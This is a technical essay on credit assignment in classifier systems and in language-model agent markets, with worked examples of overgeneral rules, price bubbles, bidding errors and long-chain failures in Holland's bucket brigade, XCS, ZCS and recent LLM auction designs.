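A rule may also gain strength from the states in which it applies. In 1999 the economists Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig described a good-state bias, in which a learner that compares rules by their average past earnings will favour rules that apply only in good states.

Suppose that in a good state the best action earns 100 and the next best earns 90, while in a bad state the best action earns 20. A broad rule applies in both states and always takes the best action. A narrow rule applies only in the good state and takes the second-best action. If the two states are equally common, the broad rule averages 60 and the narrow one averages 90. The narrow rule therefore wins the auction in the good state, and the system earns 90 there instead of 100.

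The gap widens once the broad rule acts only in the bad state. It then earns 20 a turn, and its strength falls from 600 to 200, while the narrow rule's is 900. The genetic algorithm will tend to breed from the narrow rule, even though it is the worse one, and may delete the broad rule, which is the only one that covers the bad state.

Unlike a strong overgeneral rule, the narrow rule needs no subsidy from other states. But both benefit from the same weakness in the accounts, where a single number for strength mixes how well a rule acts with how valuable its states are.

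### Selecting rules for accuracy

Wilson's solution was a system called XCS (1995), which breeds rules according to how well they predict payments, however large or small the payments are. Every rule keeps three numbers: a prediction p of the payment that follows its action, an estimate ε of the usual error in that prediction, and a fitness F. When a payment R arrives, the program updates the rules that recommended the chosen action. In Bull's account, there are five steps:

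1. Move the error estimate towards the latest error: ε becomes ε + β(|R − p| − ε).
2. Move the prediction towards the payment: p becomes p + β(R − p).
3. Turn the error into an accuracy κ. If ε is below a tolerated error ε₀, κ is 1. Otherwise κ = α(ε₀/ε)^ν, which falls quickly as the error grows.
4. Divide each rule's κ by the total for all the rules in the group, to get its relative accuracy κ′.
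5. Move the fitness towards that share: F becomes F + β(κ′ − F).

β is the learning rate, and α and ν control how heavily XCS penalizes errors. To choose an action, XCS averages the predictions of the rules that recommend each possible action, giving fitter rules more weight. Usually, it then takes the action with the highest average in half of its trials and a random action in the other half.

In the example with states A and B, the general rule predicts about 500 and is wrong by about 500 every time. If the tolerated error is 10, α is 0.1 and ν is 5, its accuracy is 0.1 × (10/500)^5, or about three ten-billionths. The correct rule in B predicts 100, is always right, and has an accuracy of 1.

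XCS may still choose the wrong action in B. The two rules recommend different actions, so they belong to different groups and don't compete for fitness. As long as no other rule recommends the wrong action in B, the general rule's relative accuracy there is 1, and XCS predicts 500 from the wrong action and 100 from the right one. Pier Luca Lanzi describes this as a general weakness of relative accuracy, since a rule with no rivals in a situation gets a high fitness however inaccurate it is.

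To correct this, XCS needs another rule that covers only state B, recommends the wrong action, and predicts 0. XCS breeds together rules that recommend the same action, so the general rule can produce this more specific rule as offspring. Random trials can then show that the new rule is accurate, and it receives almost all the fitness in its group. The prediction for the wrong action falls to about 0, and XCS chooses the right action, worth 100. So XCS has to keep accurate rules about bad actions as well as good ones.

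Judging rules by accuracy also removes the good-state bias, but wastefully. The broad rule in the earlier example predicts 60 and is wrong by 40 in both states, even though it always takes the best action. XCS would replace it with two rules, one that predicts 100 in the good state and one that predicts 20 in the bad state. The best action then wins in the good state, because its prediction of 100 is higher than the narrow rule's 90. But XCS now uses two rules to choose the action that one rule already chose in both states, only because the payments varied.

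*Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* makes the most direct comparison, between XCS and a version that bases fitness on strength. Strong overgeneral rules are fit in the strength-based version but not in XCS. XCS has a different weakness when rewards are noisier in some states than in others. Suppose a correct rule earns either 40 or 160 with equal probability in one state. It predicts 100 and is always wrong by 60. A more general rule covers both that state and an equally common one where the reward is always 90. It predicts 95 with an average error of only 32.5, so it looks more accurate than the correct rule.

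Bull reports mixed results from other studies. XCS solved several well-known test problems optimally, while Wilson's original results for ZCS were good but not optimal. Later work got optimal results from ZCS on some of the same kinds of problem, although ZCS was sensitive to its settings. ZCS also beat XCS in some noisy tasks, and NEWBOOLE, another strength-based system, was competitive with XCS on a set of yes-or-no classification problems. Selecting for accuracy fixes the problem of strong overgeneral rules, but it does not give better results on every task.

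It also slows learning, since XCS must learn rules for bad actions too. *Accuracy-based Learning Classifier Systems* proposes a more efficient variant, UCS, that learns only the best action for each state. UCS can do this because its training examples include the right answer, which a program learning from rewards alone does not have.

The largest thing XCS gave up was the economy, since its rules do not pay one another. After each step, the program takes the highest prediction for the new state, discounts it, and uses it to correct the predictions of the rules behind the previous action. This is a form of Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Because Wilson fixed the fault by removing the market, the success of XCS is little evidence that new systems with a market will avoid the fault.

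### Who can free-ride in the new markets?

Economy of Minds lets only one agent act at each step and pays the terminal reward only to the last agent to act. This prevents the simplest form of free riding, in which an agent collects the reward merely by being active at the end. An agent also can't list itself as a contributor, because the program records who acted. Both points follow from the system's rules, not from an experiment.

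The auction also protects against an agent that does nothing. In the earlier example of the planner, solver and answering agent, the answering agent bids 8 once the solver has finished. An idle agent has to bid more than 8 to take that turn. If it pays 9 and leaves the state unchanged, it can get at most 8 from the answering agent, so it loses at least 1. Under Holland's lottery, an idle rule could win by chance with a bid of 6 and then receive 8. But even in Economy of Minds, an idle agent could profit if its turn changed which agents wake without improving the answer.

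Strong overgeneral agents are a more serious concern, because each agent makes the same bid in every state in which it wakes. Suppose a general agent with a bid of 400 wakes in both A and B, and the states are worth the same as before:

| State | Most that any agent can earn | General agent earns | General agent pays | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

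If the states are equally common, the agent makes an average of 100 a turn and survives as long as the rent is lower than that. If the correct agent for state B then enters the market, the program sets the new agent's bid just above the highest rival's, at a little over 400. The new agent pays that bid but earns only 100 a turn, so it loses more than 300 each time and goes bankrupt. The program might then try to repair the new agent's prompts, although there was nothing wrong with them.

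A specialist for state A would solve the problem. It would also enter with a bid of just over 400, but it would earn 1,000 a turn and take A away from the general agent, which would then go bankrupt in B. A correct agent could then enter B with a very low bid. But new agents are often variations on the richest one. If that is the general agent, many of its offspring will probably wake in both states too, and they can keep raising the bid until it nears the average value of 500.

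Qi and colleagues prove a lemma about the removal of what they call malicious agents, but it doesn't cover the general agent. The lemma says that an agent will eventually go bankrupt if its bid exceeds its expected income by at least some fixed amount in every recurring state in which it is eligible. This assumes that payoffs are bounded and do not drift and that the program keeps charging rent. The general agent doesn't meet the condition because it makes a profit in A. The proof also relies on the agent's average profit per turn being negative, and the general agent's is positive.

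According to their Theorem 1, the highest surviving bid in a state ends up close to what the best available agent would earn there. The proof has a gap at the same point. Its argument that the bid can't stay above that value counts only the agent's profits and losses in that state. For the general agent in B, that total falls by 400 every turn, which would mean that the agent must go bankrupt. But its account also receives 600 for every turn in A, so it can survive while bidding 400 in B, above the theorem's maximum of 100.

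The other half of the proof has a similar gap. It shows that a good newcomer has a chance of surviving, but it counts only the newcomer's income in one state. A newcomer that does well there could still go bankrupt from losses in other states.

The gap would largely close for the general agent if near-best specialists kept arriving and surviving in every state, not just the one under discussion. Competition would then limit an agent's profit in any state to about the size of the random premium that newcomers add to their bids. If the premium were at most 1, the general agent could make no more than 1 a turn in A, so it could not cover a loss of hundreds in B unless A were hundreds of times as common. The finance experiment trained on only 30 tasks, which seems far too few to count on this happening. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the bids are a coarse guide to value and that "each bid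 averages over instances on which the agent wins", but they don't discuss how an agent could use profits in one state to survive losses in another.

Raising the rent would be a poor defence because it charges every agent the same amount, including useful ones that seldom act. On the MATH problems, a tenfold increase in rent lowered average accuracy by about two points.

In the experiments, the market removed some unproductive agents. Qi and colleagues tracked each agent's wealth on three of the 24 layers in the chip-design task. On one layer, both descendants of an agent that summarised past attempts failed to earn back their rent and went bankrupt. However, the wealth curves show only each agent's total, so we can't tell from them whether profits in one kind of state were covering losses in another.

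Qi and colleagues came closer to testing overgeneral agents when they added a generalist to the finance experiment. It multiplied around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks but then shrank back to a single agent, while some specialist groups grew to between five and eight. They attribute the decline to the generalist's prompt filling up with broad, diluted instructions. The fixed bid could also explain it. An agent that is useful in many states of different value has to bid the same amount in all of them, so specialists can outbid it in the valuable states and it overpays in the rest. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the result is mildly reassuring about takeovers by generalists, although it does not show whether the surviving generalist was acting in states where it did harm.

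Good-state bias should be weaker in Economy of Minds than in a classifier system. A rule's strength rises with its income, but an agent's wealth is its accumulated profit after paying for its turns, and most of that profit disappears once several agents compete for a valuable state. Until then, an agent that wakes only in valuable states can become the richest in the population and the main source of new prompts, even if it acts no better than the others. This is an inference from the payment rules. A short training run would make this outcome more likely.

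The sequential auctions of Gemp and colleagues let an agent bid differently in different states, so a general agent could learn to bid high in A and almost nothing in B. In the two retrieval tasks, the bidding networks see almost nothing except the assessor's scores, so how well this works depends on those scores. If the assessor gives the general agent a 7 in both A and B, its network can learn only one bid for the two states, and that bid will reflect their average. The averaging that produced strong overgeneral rules would then recur among states with the same score. Gemp and colleagues did not test for this.

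Reward in the trained swarms of Xu and colleagues works more like the old shared reward, because an agent can keep some of the credit for a success even if its turn contributed nothing. Replaying the turn with the runner-up in the agent's place counteracts this, since an agent whose turn added nothing gains no advantage from the comparison.

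## Why did bids stop matching what actions were worth?

A strong overgeneral rule overpays in some states because it uses one account for several states. Bids can also go wrong when an agent acts in only one state. In a bucket brigade, most agents never receive the outside reward and earn only what the next agent bids, so a bid matches the worth of an action only if the later bids do too. An agent can overpay and still make a profit if later bids are too high, and a useful agent can't recover its costs if they are too low.

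### Buying high and selling higher

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 and three agents work on it in turn. The first agent, the searcher, pays its bid to the house, and each later agent pays its bid to the agent before it.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Summariser | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Writer | 13 | 10 | −3 |

The searcher and the summariser each pay more than the whole task is worth, yet both make money. Only the writer loses money, and only when the task ends. Trade creates no money, so the other two agents' gains come out of the writer's account. The writer loses 3 each time. The searcher and the summariser get 1 each, and the house gets the other 1 because it collects 11 for a task that pays 10.

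If the writer starts with 30, it can do this ten times before it goes bankrupt. Until then the other two agents look successful, and a program that breeds from its richest agents may copy them. In Economy of Minds, the writer's replacement bids only slightly more than zero if it has no rival in that state. The summariser could therefore pay 12 for something that now sells for almost nothing. This crash follows from the rules, but no experiment has shown it.

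New agents can also keep a bubble going, because each one brings starting wealth from outside the market. Baum and Durdanovic found that agents in their economy quickly exploited this kind of inflow.

Rising bids are not a sign of trouble in themselves. As Baum and Durdanovic point out, an agent goes broke unless the next bid is, on average, higher than its own. They recorded the bids in one run of their economy on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. The reward was 13, and these are the accounts before taxes:

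| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| a1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| a1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| a1198 | 13.741 | 13 | −0.741 |

(Agent a1198 also won a fifth auction, at 13.853, but it paid that bid to itself.)

The pattern is the same as in the invented example, with rising prices and a loss for the last buyer. But a1198 overpaid by less than 6%, and it made money on other puzzles. Over the whole run, the last bid was close to the reward on average, and bids stayed low when the agents failed to solve a puzzle. The bids were informative about how near the agents were to a solution. Telling a healthy market from a bubble requires comparing the final bids with the rewards over many tasks.

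### When wealth sets the bid

In Holland's system, a rule bids a fixed fraction of its strength. While its income is steady, its strength settles at the level where the bid equals the income. When its income changes, the bid no longer matches it until the strength settles again, and the change passes to other rules because one rule's bid is another rule's income.

Suppose a rule bids a tenth of its strength and normally earns 10 a turn, so its strength has settled at 100. A lucky reward then lifts its strength to 200, and it bids 20 for a turn that is still worth 10. Its strength falls back toward 100 by a tenth of the gap each turn, while the rule before it receives 20, then 19, then 18.1. If that earlier rule also started at 100, its strength rises for about nine turns to 139, and it then bids 13.9 for a turn that will soon be worth 10 again. The strength of the rule before that one peaks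 even later.

Higher bids make the earlier rules richer, and richer rules bid more. After a single windfall the wave dies away, but it need not do so if rules can pay each other in a circle. Imagine that one rule turns a robot to the left and another turns it back to the right. Each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it. They will go on paying each other about 10.5 a turn without ever earning a reward. A rule that could finish the task for a reward of 8 cannot sustain a bid above 8, so if the highest bid always wins, the two turning rules can shut it out. Taxes would eventually drain the loop, and Holland's lottery would sometimes let the finishing rule in. (Both examples are calculations from Holland's formula, not recorded runs.)

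Baum reported a related problem in 1999. According to Qi and colleagues, he found that adaptive bid rules, under which agents keep revising their bids, can produce "inflationary speculative bubbles".

In the most direct modern test, Qi and colleagues found that their fixed newcomer bids worked better than Holland-style bids proportional to wealth, bids written by the language model, or a single constant bid for every agent. They give no scores for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was, which alternative came second, or whether any of them produced a bubble.

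The constant bid must have failed for a different reason, because it cannot inflate. If every agent bids 5 and the reward is 10, each agent except the last pays 5 and receives 5. Only the last makes a profit, so the agents whose earlier actions led to the reward get no credit for it, and rent will gradually bankrupt them. Because all the bids are equal, the program also picks the winner of each auction at random.

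Bids can vary without making an economy unstable. In Baum and Durdanovic's economy, each agent simulated its own move, estimated the value of the resulting state, and bid that amount. Its wealth affected the bid only in that it could not bid more than it owned. In one stacking puzzle, the typical bid was roughly a linear function of the number of blocks already in the right place. Bids changed a great deal from state to state, yet sequences of hundreds of agents remained stable.

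However, an agent's bidding formula never changed during its life. Bad formulas disappeared when their owners went broke, and mutation supplied new ones. This is consistent with what Qi and colleagues found, and it suggests that the danger comes from agents revising their bids in response to their own wealth or recent prices. Bids that depend on the state of the task seem much safer.

### How newcomers push prices up

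In the earlier Economy of Minds example, newcomers bid up the solver's turn from 5 towards the 8 that it brings in. If each adds a premium of 0.6, they enter at 5.6, 6.2, 6.8, 7.4 and 8.0. Before rent, the newcomer at 8.0 breaks even, and the next one, at 8.6, loses 0.6 every time it acts.

Each increase in the solver's bid also raises the income of the planner, which acts before the solver, so variants of the planner can afford to bid more too. In this way the value of the final reward spreads back through the chain.

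The price can still go above 8, though. If a solver that bids 8.6 starts with a wealth of 12, it acts 20 times before its money runs out. During those turns the planner's job brings in 8.6, so a new planner that enters at 8.3 makes a profit. When the solver runs out of money and the price drops back to 8.0, that planner starts to lose 0.3 a turn. The result is a small bubble, and the entry rule can keep producing more of them because it makes every newcomer bid above the current price, even when that price is right.

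In the market described in Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, a new agent could enter only if it had a higher expected return than its direct competitors. This rule is stricter than the one in Economy of Minds, which tests new agents only after admitting them.

With a premium of 0.1, the climb from 5 to 8 would take 30 newcomers. A larger premium would need fewer but would overshoot by more. The finance experiment trained on only 30 tasks, so many of its prices were probably still rising when it ended.

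If all the competing agents set their bids in the same state, each newcomer outbids everyone already there, so the highest bidder is the newest survivor. The auction in a young market therefore mostly selects whichever agent arrived last, until bankruptcies have removed enough bad agents. This may help explain why the finance economy lost only 4.5 points without its auctions, but nobody has tested this explanation.

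The theorem of Qi and colleagues has another limit besides the gap concerning agents that act in several states. It counts the next agent's bid as part of an agent's income, so it compares bids with market prices and not directly with the outside reward. In the bubble at the start of this section, the summariser's bid passes the test because it is 12 and the summariser's income is 13. The searcher's bid of 11 also passes, and only the writer's bid fails.

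To rule out the bubble, we have to work backwards. The writer's price must fall to 10, then the summariser's, and then the searcher's. But each correction changes the income of the agent before it, while the theorem assumes that average incomes stay the same. The theorem describes where prices should settle if the rest of the market doesn't change, but it doesn't show much about how long they might be wrong before then.

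The proof also allows for good newcomers failing through bad luck. Suppose an agent pays 5 for a turn that brings in 10 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. It gains 3 a turn on average. If it starts with 5 and leaves the market at zero, it still has a one in four chance of eventually going bankrupt, even without rent. Starting with 10 cuts the chance to one in 16, and 20 cuts it to one in 256. More starting wealth protects good agents, but it also lets overpriced agents keep bidding for longer.

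### Learning to bid too little

The bidding networks of Gemp and colleagues have to learn a shading factor, the fraction of a state's value to bid. A lower factor means more profit from each win but fewer wins. If a state is worth 55 cents to an agent and its best rival bids 40, the ideal factor is just above 40/55, or about 0.73. But the agent does not see the rival's bid, so it has to learn the factor from its own wins, losses and profits.

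PPO went wrong because it judged each bid against the agent's average past profit. In the early stages rivals bid little, and an agent could win with a factor of 0.5 and keep 27.5 cents. Suppose its average profit has reached 25 cents when a rival starts to bid 40:

- The agent tries a factor of 0.7, bids 38.5 and loses. Its profit of zero is 25 cents below average, so PPO makes bids like that one less likely. The agent should have bid more.
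- It tries 0.8, bids 44 and wins. Its profit is 11 cents, which is still 14 below average, so PPO discourages that bid too.

Both results lower the factor, although the agent needs to raise it. The average adapts slowly because each new profit counts for only 1% of it. If each loss enters the average as a zero, the agent would have to lose about 82 times in a row before a profit of 11 cents exceeded the average.

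Mirror descent avoids this because it adjusts the factor only according to wins and losses. If the step is about 10%, a factor of 0.7 that loses moves up towards 0.77. At 0.77, the agent would win with a bid of about 42.5 cents, and the next adjustment would lower the factor again, so the agent's bid hovers around the rival's.

In News Market, the PPO market had a success rate of 40.0% and took 1.85 steps per task, against 73.4% and 3.12 steps for mirror descent. The search agents probably bid too little under PPO, so an agent that writes answers won the auction and ended the task before the evidence was complete. Gemp and colleagues measured the success rates and steps, but this explanation is an inference. PPO also took fewer steps in HotpotQA, 1.65 against 2.37.

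PPO worked in other markets, including the one that beat the other methods on olympiad mathematics. In the synthetic translation task with two competitors for each step, PPO and mirror descent both kept the market going, while Thompson sampling and a Bayes-optimal bidder, both more sophisticated, struggled. Thompson sampling draws its bid at random from around its estimate of the rival's bid, so even when the estimate is right, half of the draws are too low and lose. The Bayes-optimal bidder chooses the bid with the highest expected profit under its current beliefs. It often bids below its own estimate of the rival's price, loses as expected, and becomes more certain of a belief it has never properly tested. With four competitors for each step, both Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal bidder worked. Whether a bidder learns to bid high enough seems to depend on both its learning rule and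 the amount of competition.

### Asking a language model for its price

A designer could try to avoid these learning problems by asking the language model what a turn is worth. To answer, the model would have to predict at least its chance of success and the cost of the attempt. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models for both predictions on 93 real software repairs and compared them with the results.

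| Model | Forecast success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

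The models were similar in ability but very different in confidence. All of them underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. Only the two Claude models predicted success better than guessing the average success rate for every task.

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids. The models did not choose these bids themselves. In this auction a model offers to do a job for a price, so a low bid wins, and the break-even bid is

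bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) ÷ p

where p is the forecast chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failure. Each model competed alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1, and won if its bid was below the limit.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 had the same success rate, so if an attempt cost each of them 10 cents, both should have bid about $0.61. But their average forecasts imply bids of $0.26 for Gemini and $1.32 for GPT-5.2, which is above any possible limit. In the simulation, where forecasts varied from task to task, Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

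Gemini also made the largest profit, about 30 cents per task, while GPT-5.2 made less than one cent. With perfect knowledge of which tasks it could solve, GPT-5.2 would have made 38.5 cents. A market that removes unprofitable agents would have kept Gemini despite its overconfidence, and one that also charged rent might well have removed GPT-5.2, which was underconfident.

Showing the models a summary of their record on the other tasks reduced a standard measure of the gap between their stated confidence and actual success from 0.107 to 0.062. But average profit barely changed, going from 8.5 cents to 8.2. Such a summary can correct a model's general level of confidence, but it can't identify which task the model is about to fail. The models tested were available in April 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the exact errors may be out of date.

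In a bucket brigade, a model that set its own price would also have to predict what the next agent will pay. The closest evidence on how language models handle such a problem comes from a simulated asset market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models through an experiment originally designed for people. Six traders forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and their forecasts determine the price:

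price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth. If everyone forecasts 80, the price is 79, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true.

The traders earn up to 1,300 points a period for forecasting the price accurately and nothing if they miss by more than 7. The price depends on all their forecasts, so knowing the asset's real value doesn't help much if the others expect a different price. Suppose five traders forecast 80 and a sixth, who has worked out the real value, forecasts 60. The price is then 75.9, so the five earn about 848 points each and the sixth earns nothing.

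Some models settled on the real value of 60, and others produced bubbles much like those of human traders. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble only when the price stayed above 300, five times the real value, for at least three periods. In markets that mixed different models, identical set-ups sometimes stayed calm and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the models were kinds that formed bubbles when trading among themselves. Advanced models that had forecast sensibly on their own began to follow trends when they traded with trend-followers, which could raise their profits but also make prices more volatile.

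The result carries over only in part, because the traders were forecasting prices, not bidding for the right to act. Bubbles should be shorter in an agent market, where the terminal reward arrives at the end of every task and whoever paid too much takes the loss immediately. But more capable models may not prevent bubbles, since a clever agent may still pay an inflated price if it expects to sell at a profit before the task ends.

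So far, the main designs have given language models little opportunity to speculate. The trained swarms of Xu and colleagues let the language model choose its bid, but the bid is a share of the eventual reward, so no agent can offer more than the full reward.

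## Why did long chains of rules fail?

In a bucket brigade, a reward goes first to the last rule in the chain and moves back only one link each time the whole chain runs. So even when every bid was moving towards the right value, the first rules in a long chain could act correctly dozens of times and still have almost no strength. The program was likely to delete them before the reward reached them.

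### One link per pass

Suppose three rules always act in the same order and no other rule competes with them. Each starts with a strength of 0 and bids a tenth of its strength. The last one receives a reward of 100.

| After pass | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 3 | 1 | 28 | 271 |
| 10 | 70 | 264 | 651 |
| 30 | 589 | 816 | 958 |

On the first pass, no rule has anything to bid, so only rule 3 gains. On the second pass, rule 3 bids 10, which goes to rule 2. On the third pass, rule 2 bids 1, which goes to rule 1 as its first income.

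All three rules approach a strength of 1,000, as expected from Grefenstette's proof that the rules in a settled chain are equally strong. But rule 3 gets halfway there by pass 7, rule 2 by pass 17 and rule 1 by pass 27, so each extra link adds about ten passes. In a chain of ten rules, the first would need 97 passes to get halfway. After 50 passes it would have a strength of about 25, while the last rule would have 995.

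The genetic algorithm can replace the rules in a long chain before payment reaches the first one. In a ten-rule chain, the first rule gets its first payment on the tenth pass. At Holland and Burks's rate of replacement, the program writes enough new rules to fill its store in 64 cycles, which is less than seven passes.

Giving rules some starting strength only partly solves the problem. If every rule starts with 20, an early rule pays 2 and receives 2 on each pass, so it stays at 20 until the reward's effect reaches it. Meanwhile, the rules near the reward climb into the hundreds, so the early rules are still among the weakest in the store.

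### When one link is weak

Wilson and Goldberg, quoted by Cliff and Ross, described chains as fragile because their early rules tend to be weaker than later ones, however often the sequence runs. They gave two reasons. Chance events at each step make an early rule less likely to lead to the reward, and later rules usually belong to several sequences, so they are paid more often.

To see the effect of chance, suppose the right rule wins the lottery at each step nine times out of ten, and the rest of the time a worthless rule wins and pays nothing. Each rule's average income is then 90% of the next rule's bid. In a ten-rule chain where the last rule settles at 1,000, the one before it settles at 900, the one before that at 810, and the first at 387, and running the chain more times doesn't close this gap.

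A single bad link does more damage. If the program replaces the middle rule of a settled chain with one that leads nowhere, the rule before it loses its income but still pays its own bid each time it acts. Its strength falls by a tenth per turn, so after 22 turns it has lost nine-tenths of what it had. Its falling bids then reduce the income of the rule before it, and so on back to the start of the chain. The rules after the break stop acting, so they lose strength only to taxes. As a result, the rules that were setting up the right situation lose the most strength.

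Even a perfect replacement rule bids too little at first if it starts with a strength of 0, so the strength of the rule before it in the chain falls from 1,000 to about 613 and then recovers.

A settled chain is also slow to respond when the reward changes. Smith shows that the first effect of a change is multiplied at each link by the fraction of its strength that the rule there bids. If the reward in the three-rule example rises by 10%, the last rule's strength rises by 1% on the next pass, and the middle rule's rises by 0.1% on the pass after that. This damping protects early rules from random swings in the reward, but it also slows their response to lasting changes, because the rules have no mechanism for distinguishing the two.

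### A corridor of fourteen cells

Cliff and Ross, at the University of Sussex, ran the clearest experiment on chain length by accident. They were testing an addition to ZCS, the simplified classifier system in which a simulated animal looks for food on a grid. ZCS reacts only to what the animal senses at that moment, so it can't tell apart two places that look the same. They gave it one or two bits of memory, which its rules could set and read. In a small maze where two identical-looking cells needed opposite moves, one bit was enough for near-optimal performance.

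Systems that had learned a maze sometimes collapsed without warning and did about as badly as before they had learned anything. Cliff and Ross first suspected the memory. To check, they tested ZCS without memory on what they expected to be a trivial control, a winding corridor 18 cells long with food at one end. Every cell looked different and only one move in each led towards the food, but ZCS still could not learn the corridor reliably.

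They then tested shorter corridors of 6 to 14 cells, with ten runs of 10,000 trials at each length. The animal started each trial in a random cell.

- With 6 cells, ZCS learned as smoothly as it had in the easy worlds.
- With 9 cells, its performance occasionally got worse for a while.
- With 10 cells, the worst of these lapses took it almost back to where it had started.
- With 12 or more, its worst stretches were worse than moving at random.
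- With 14 cells, its average performance was hardly ever close to the best possible.

In one run with 13 cells, the animal did worse than a random walk for about 500 trials in a row, more than 8,000 trials after learning began.

Cliff and Ross traced the collapses to two causes. First, ZCS bred too many rules for cells near the food. An animal that moves perfectly passes through the cell next to the food on every trial, but it visits the far end of a 14-cell corridor only when it starts there, which is one trial in 14. ZCS also discounts reward for each step of delay, so the reward at the far end is about 85 times smaller. The right move there is worth about 12, less than the strength of 20 that each rule began with. ZCS therefore kept deleting rules for distant cells to make room for more rules for nearby ones.

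If the last rule for a distant cell disappears, ZCS creates a new one with a random action. There are eight possible moves, so the new rule is wrong seven times out of eight. When it is wrong, the animal repeats that move until the rule's strength has dropped. This explains a sudden bad trial but not a long run of them, because the animal can't finish the bad trial until ZCS has found a correct move for every cell on its way.

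Strong overgeneral rules explain the long runs. The second and seventh cells of the corridor differ in only two of their eight neighbours, but the right move is south in one and north in the other. A rule that ignores those two neighbours matches both cells. It earns well in the second cell, where the right move is worth 710, so it can easily outbid a correct rule in the seventh, where the right move is worth 128.

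To show how far such rules reach, Cliff and Ross trained ZCS on a 4-cell corridor and then examined its rules in the full 18-cell one. In eight of the 14 cells it had never seen, its rules already strongly favoured a wrong move. (In the last cell, by luck, they favoured the right one.)

Adding one or two bits of memory made the results in the corridors significantly worse. Cliff and Ross found similar instability when the animal moved through continuous space, so the grid was not the cause. They expected accuracy-based selection, as in XCS, to work better on long chains, but they did not test it.

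The corridor results come from a system that discounts rewards. A bucket brigade without discounting would not have the 85-fold gap in payments, but it would still visit the early links less often and take longer to pay them.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Rick Riolo's chapter *Bucket Brigade Performance* (1987) had examined the same problem in long sequences of classifiers. Grefenstette cites it for the finding that classifier systems had difficulty assigning credit over chains of about eight steps unless the designer added special "bridge" rules. Smith cites it for the finding that less of a change in reward is lost at each link when rules bid a larger fraction of their strength.

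The arithmetic is consistent with that result. If rules bid half their strength instead of a tenth, the first rule in a ten-rule chain gets halfway to its equilibrium strength in 19 passes instead of 97. But a rule that fails to sell its output once also loses half its strength instead of a tenth, so a single failure can make a good rule look useless. Smith suggests letting the fraction evolve separately for each rule. Rules next to an unpredictable reward could then bid cautiously, while early rules, which are shielded from most of the noise, could respond faster.

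Holland's remedy was the bridging rule, which becomes active at the start of a chain and stays active until the reward arrives. It then collects a share of the reward. The next time the chain runs, the bridging rule pays its bid directly to the rule that activated it, so the first rule in a ten-rule chain could get its first payment on the second pass instead of the tenth.

The disadvantage of a bridging rule is that it does nothing between the start and the end of a chain and is paid for being active when the reward arrives. This is also how a useless rule takes a share of a reward that other rules have earned. The payment scheme that makes bridges possible therefore also supports these parasites, and the two look the same in the accounts. Smith and Grefenstette both describe bridges as rules that a designer adds.

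*Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* (Wilson, 1987) proposed dividing the work into modules so that every chain of payments stays short, even if the whole sequence of actions is long. In Grefenstette's example of eating at a restaurant, "enter the restaurant", "get a table" and "eat" would form one chain, and "find the door" and "open the door" would form another within the first step. With ten modules of ten actions each, the whole task would take 100 actions, but no chain would have more than ten links. The program would still need to find sensible modules, which may be as hard as finding the long chain.

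### Paying for the whole episode

A more radical solution is to credit every rule that acted, much as Holland's first system did. Grefenstette compared the bucket brigade with a scheme of this kind, which he called the profit-sharing plan. At the end of an episode, every rule that acted pays one bid and receives the same fixed fraction of the reward, so the reward reaches the first rule as quickly as the last. After three passes with a fraction of one tenth, every rule is 27% of the way to its resting point, while the first rule in the bucket brigade is 0.1% of the way.

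His first test shows that the bucket brigade can also give the wrong answer after the waiting is over. The test resembles the end of a board game, with three moves per game. From one starting position, the moves lead to a win worth 1,000. From the other, the program must choose between a safe move, which leads to a reward of 300, and a trap, which leads to a loss worth 0. The same rule makes the last move in the winning game and after the trap.

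That shared rule earns so much in the winning game that it also bids high after the trap. The rule that walks into the trap receives this bid and looks successful:

| | Bucket brigade | Profit sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trap rule | 644 | 4 |
| Strength of the safe rule | 300 | 300 |
| Average reward (best possible: 650) | 526 | 628 |

The bucket brigade did only slightly better than a program that always walked into the trap, which would average 500. Grefenstette ran 1,000 games with the genetic algorithm switched off, so the payments alone caused the loss. The last rule was overgeneral, and its inflated bid overpaid the rule before it. A longer chain has more rules that can be overpaid in this way.

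The second test was larger and included the genetic algorithm. The program had to cross a grid of 288 states in eight steps, moving left, right or straight ahead at each. Rewards at the far side ranged from 0 to 1,000, and from some starting points the program could reach the best ones only by choosing correctly from the first step. Each classifier system could keep 128 rules. Grefenstette also tested LS-1, an older program that breeds complete lists of rules instead of single ones, and RUDI, his own combination of the methods. The figures are averages over five runs.

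| System | Average reward |
|---|---|
| RUDI | 943 |
| LS-1 with profit sharing to choose moves | 791 |
| LS-1 | 724 |
| Classifier system with profit sharing | 632 |
| Classifier system with the bucket brigade | 468 |
| Random moves | 250 |

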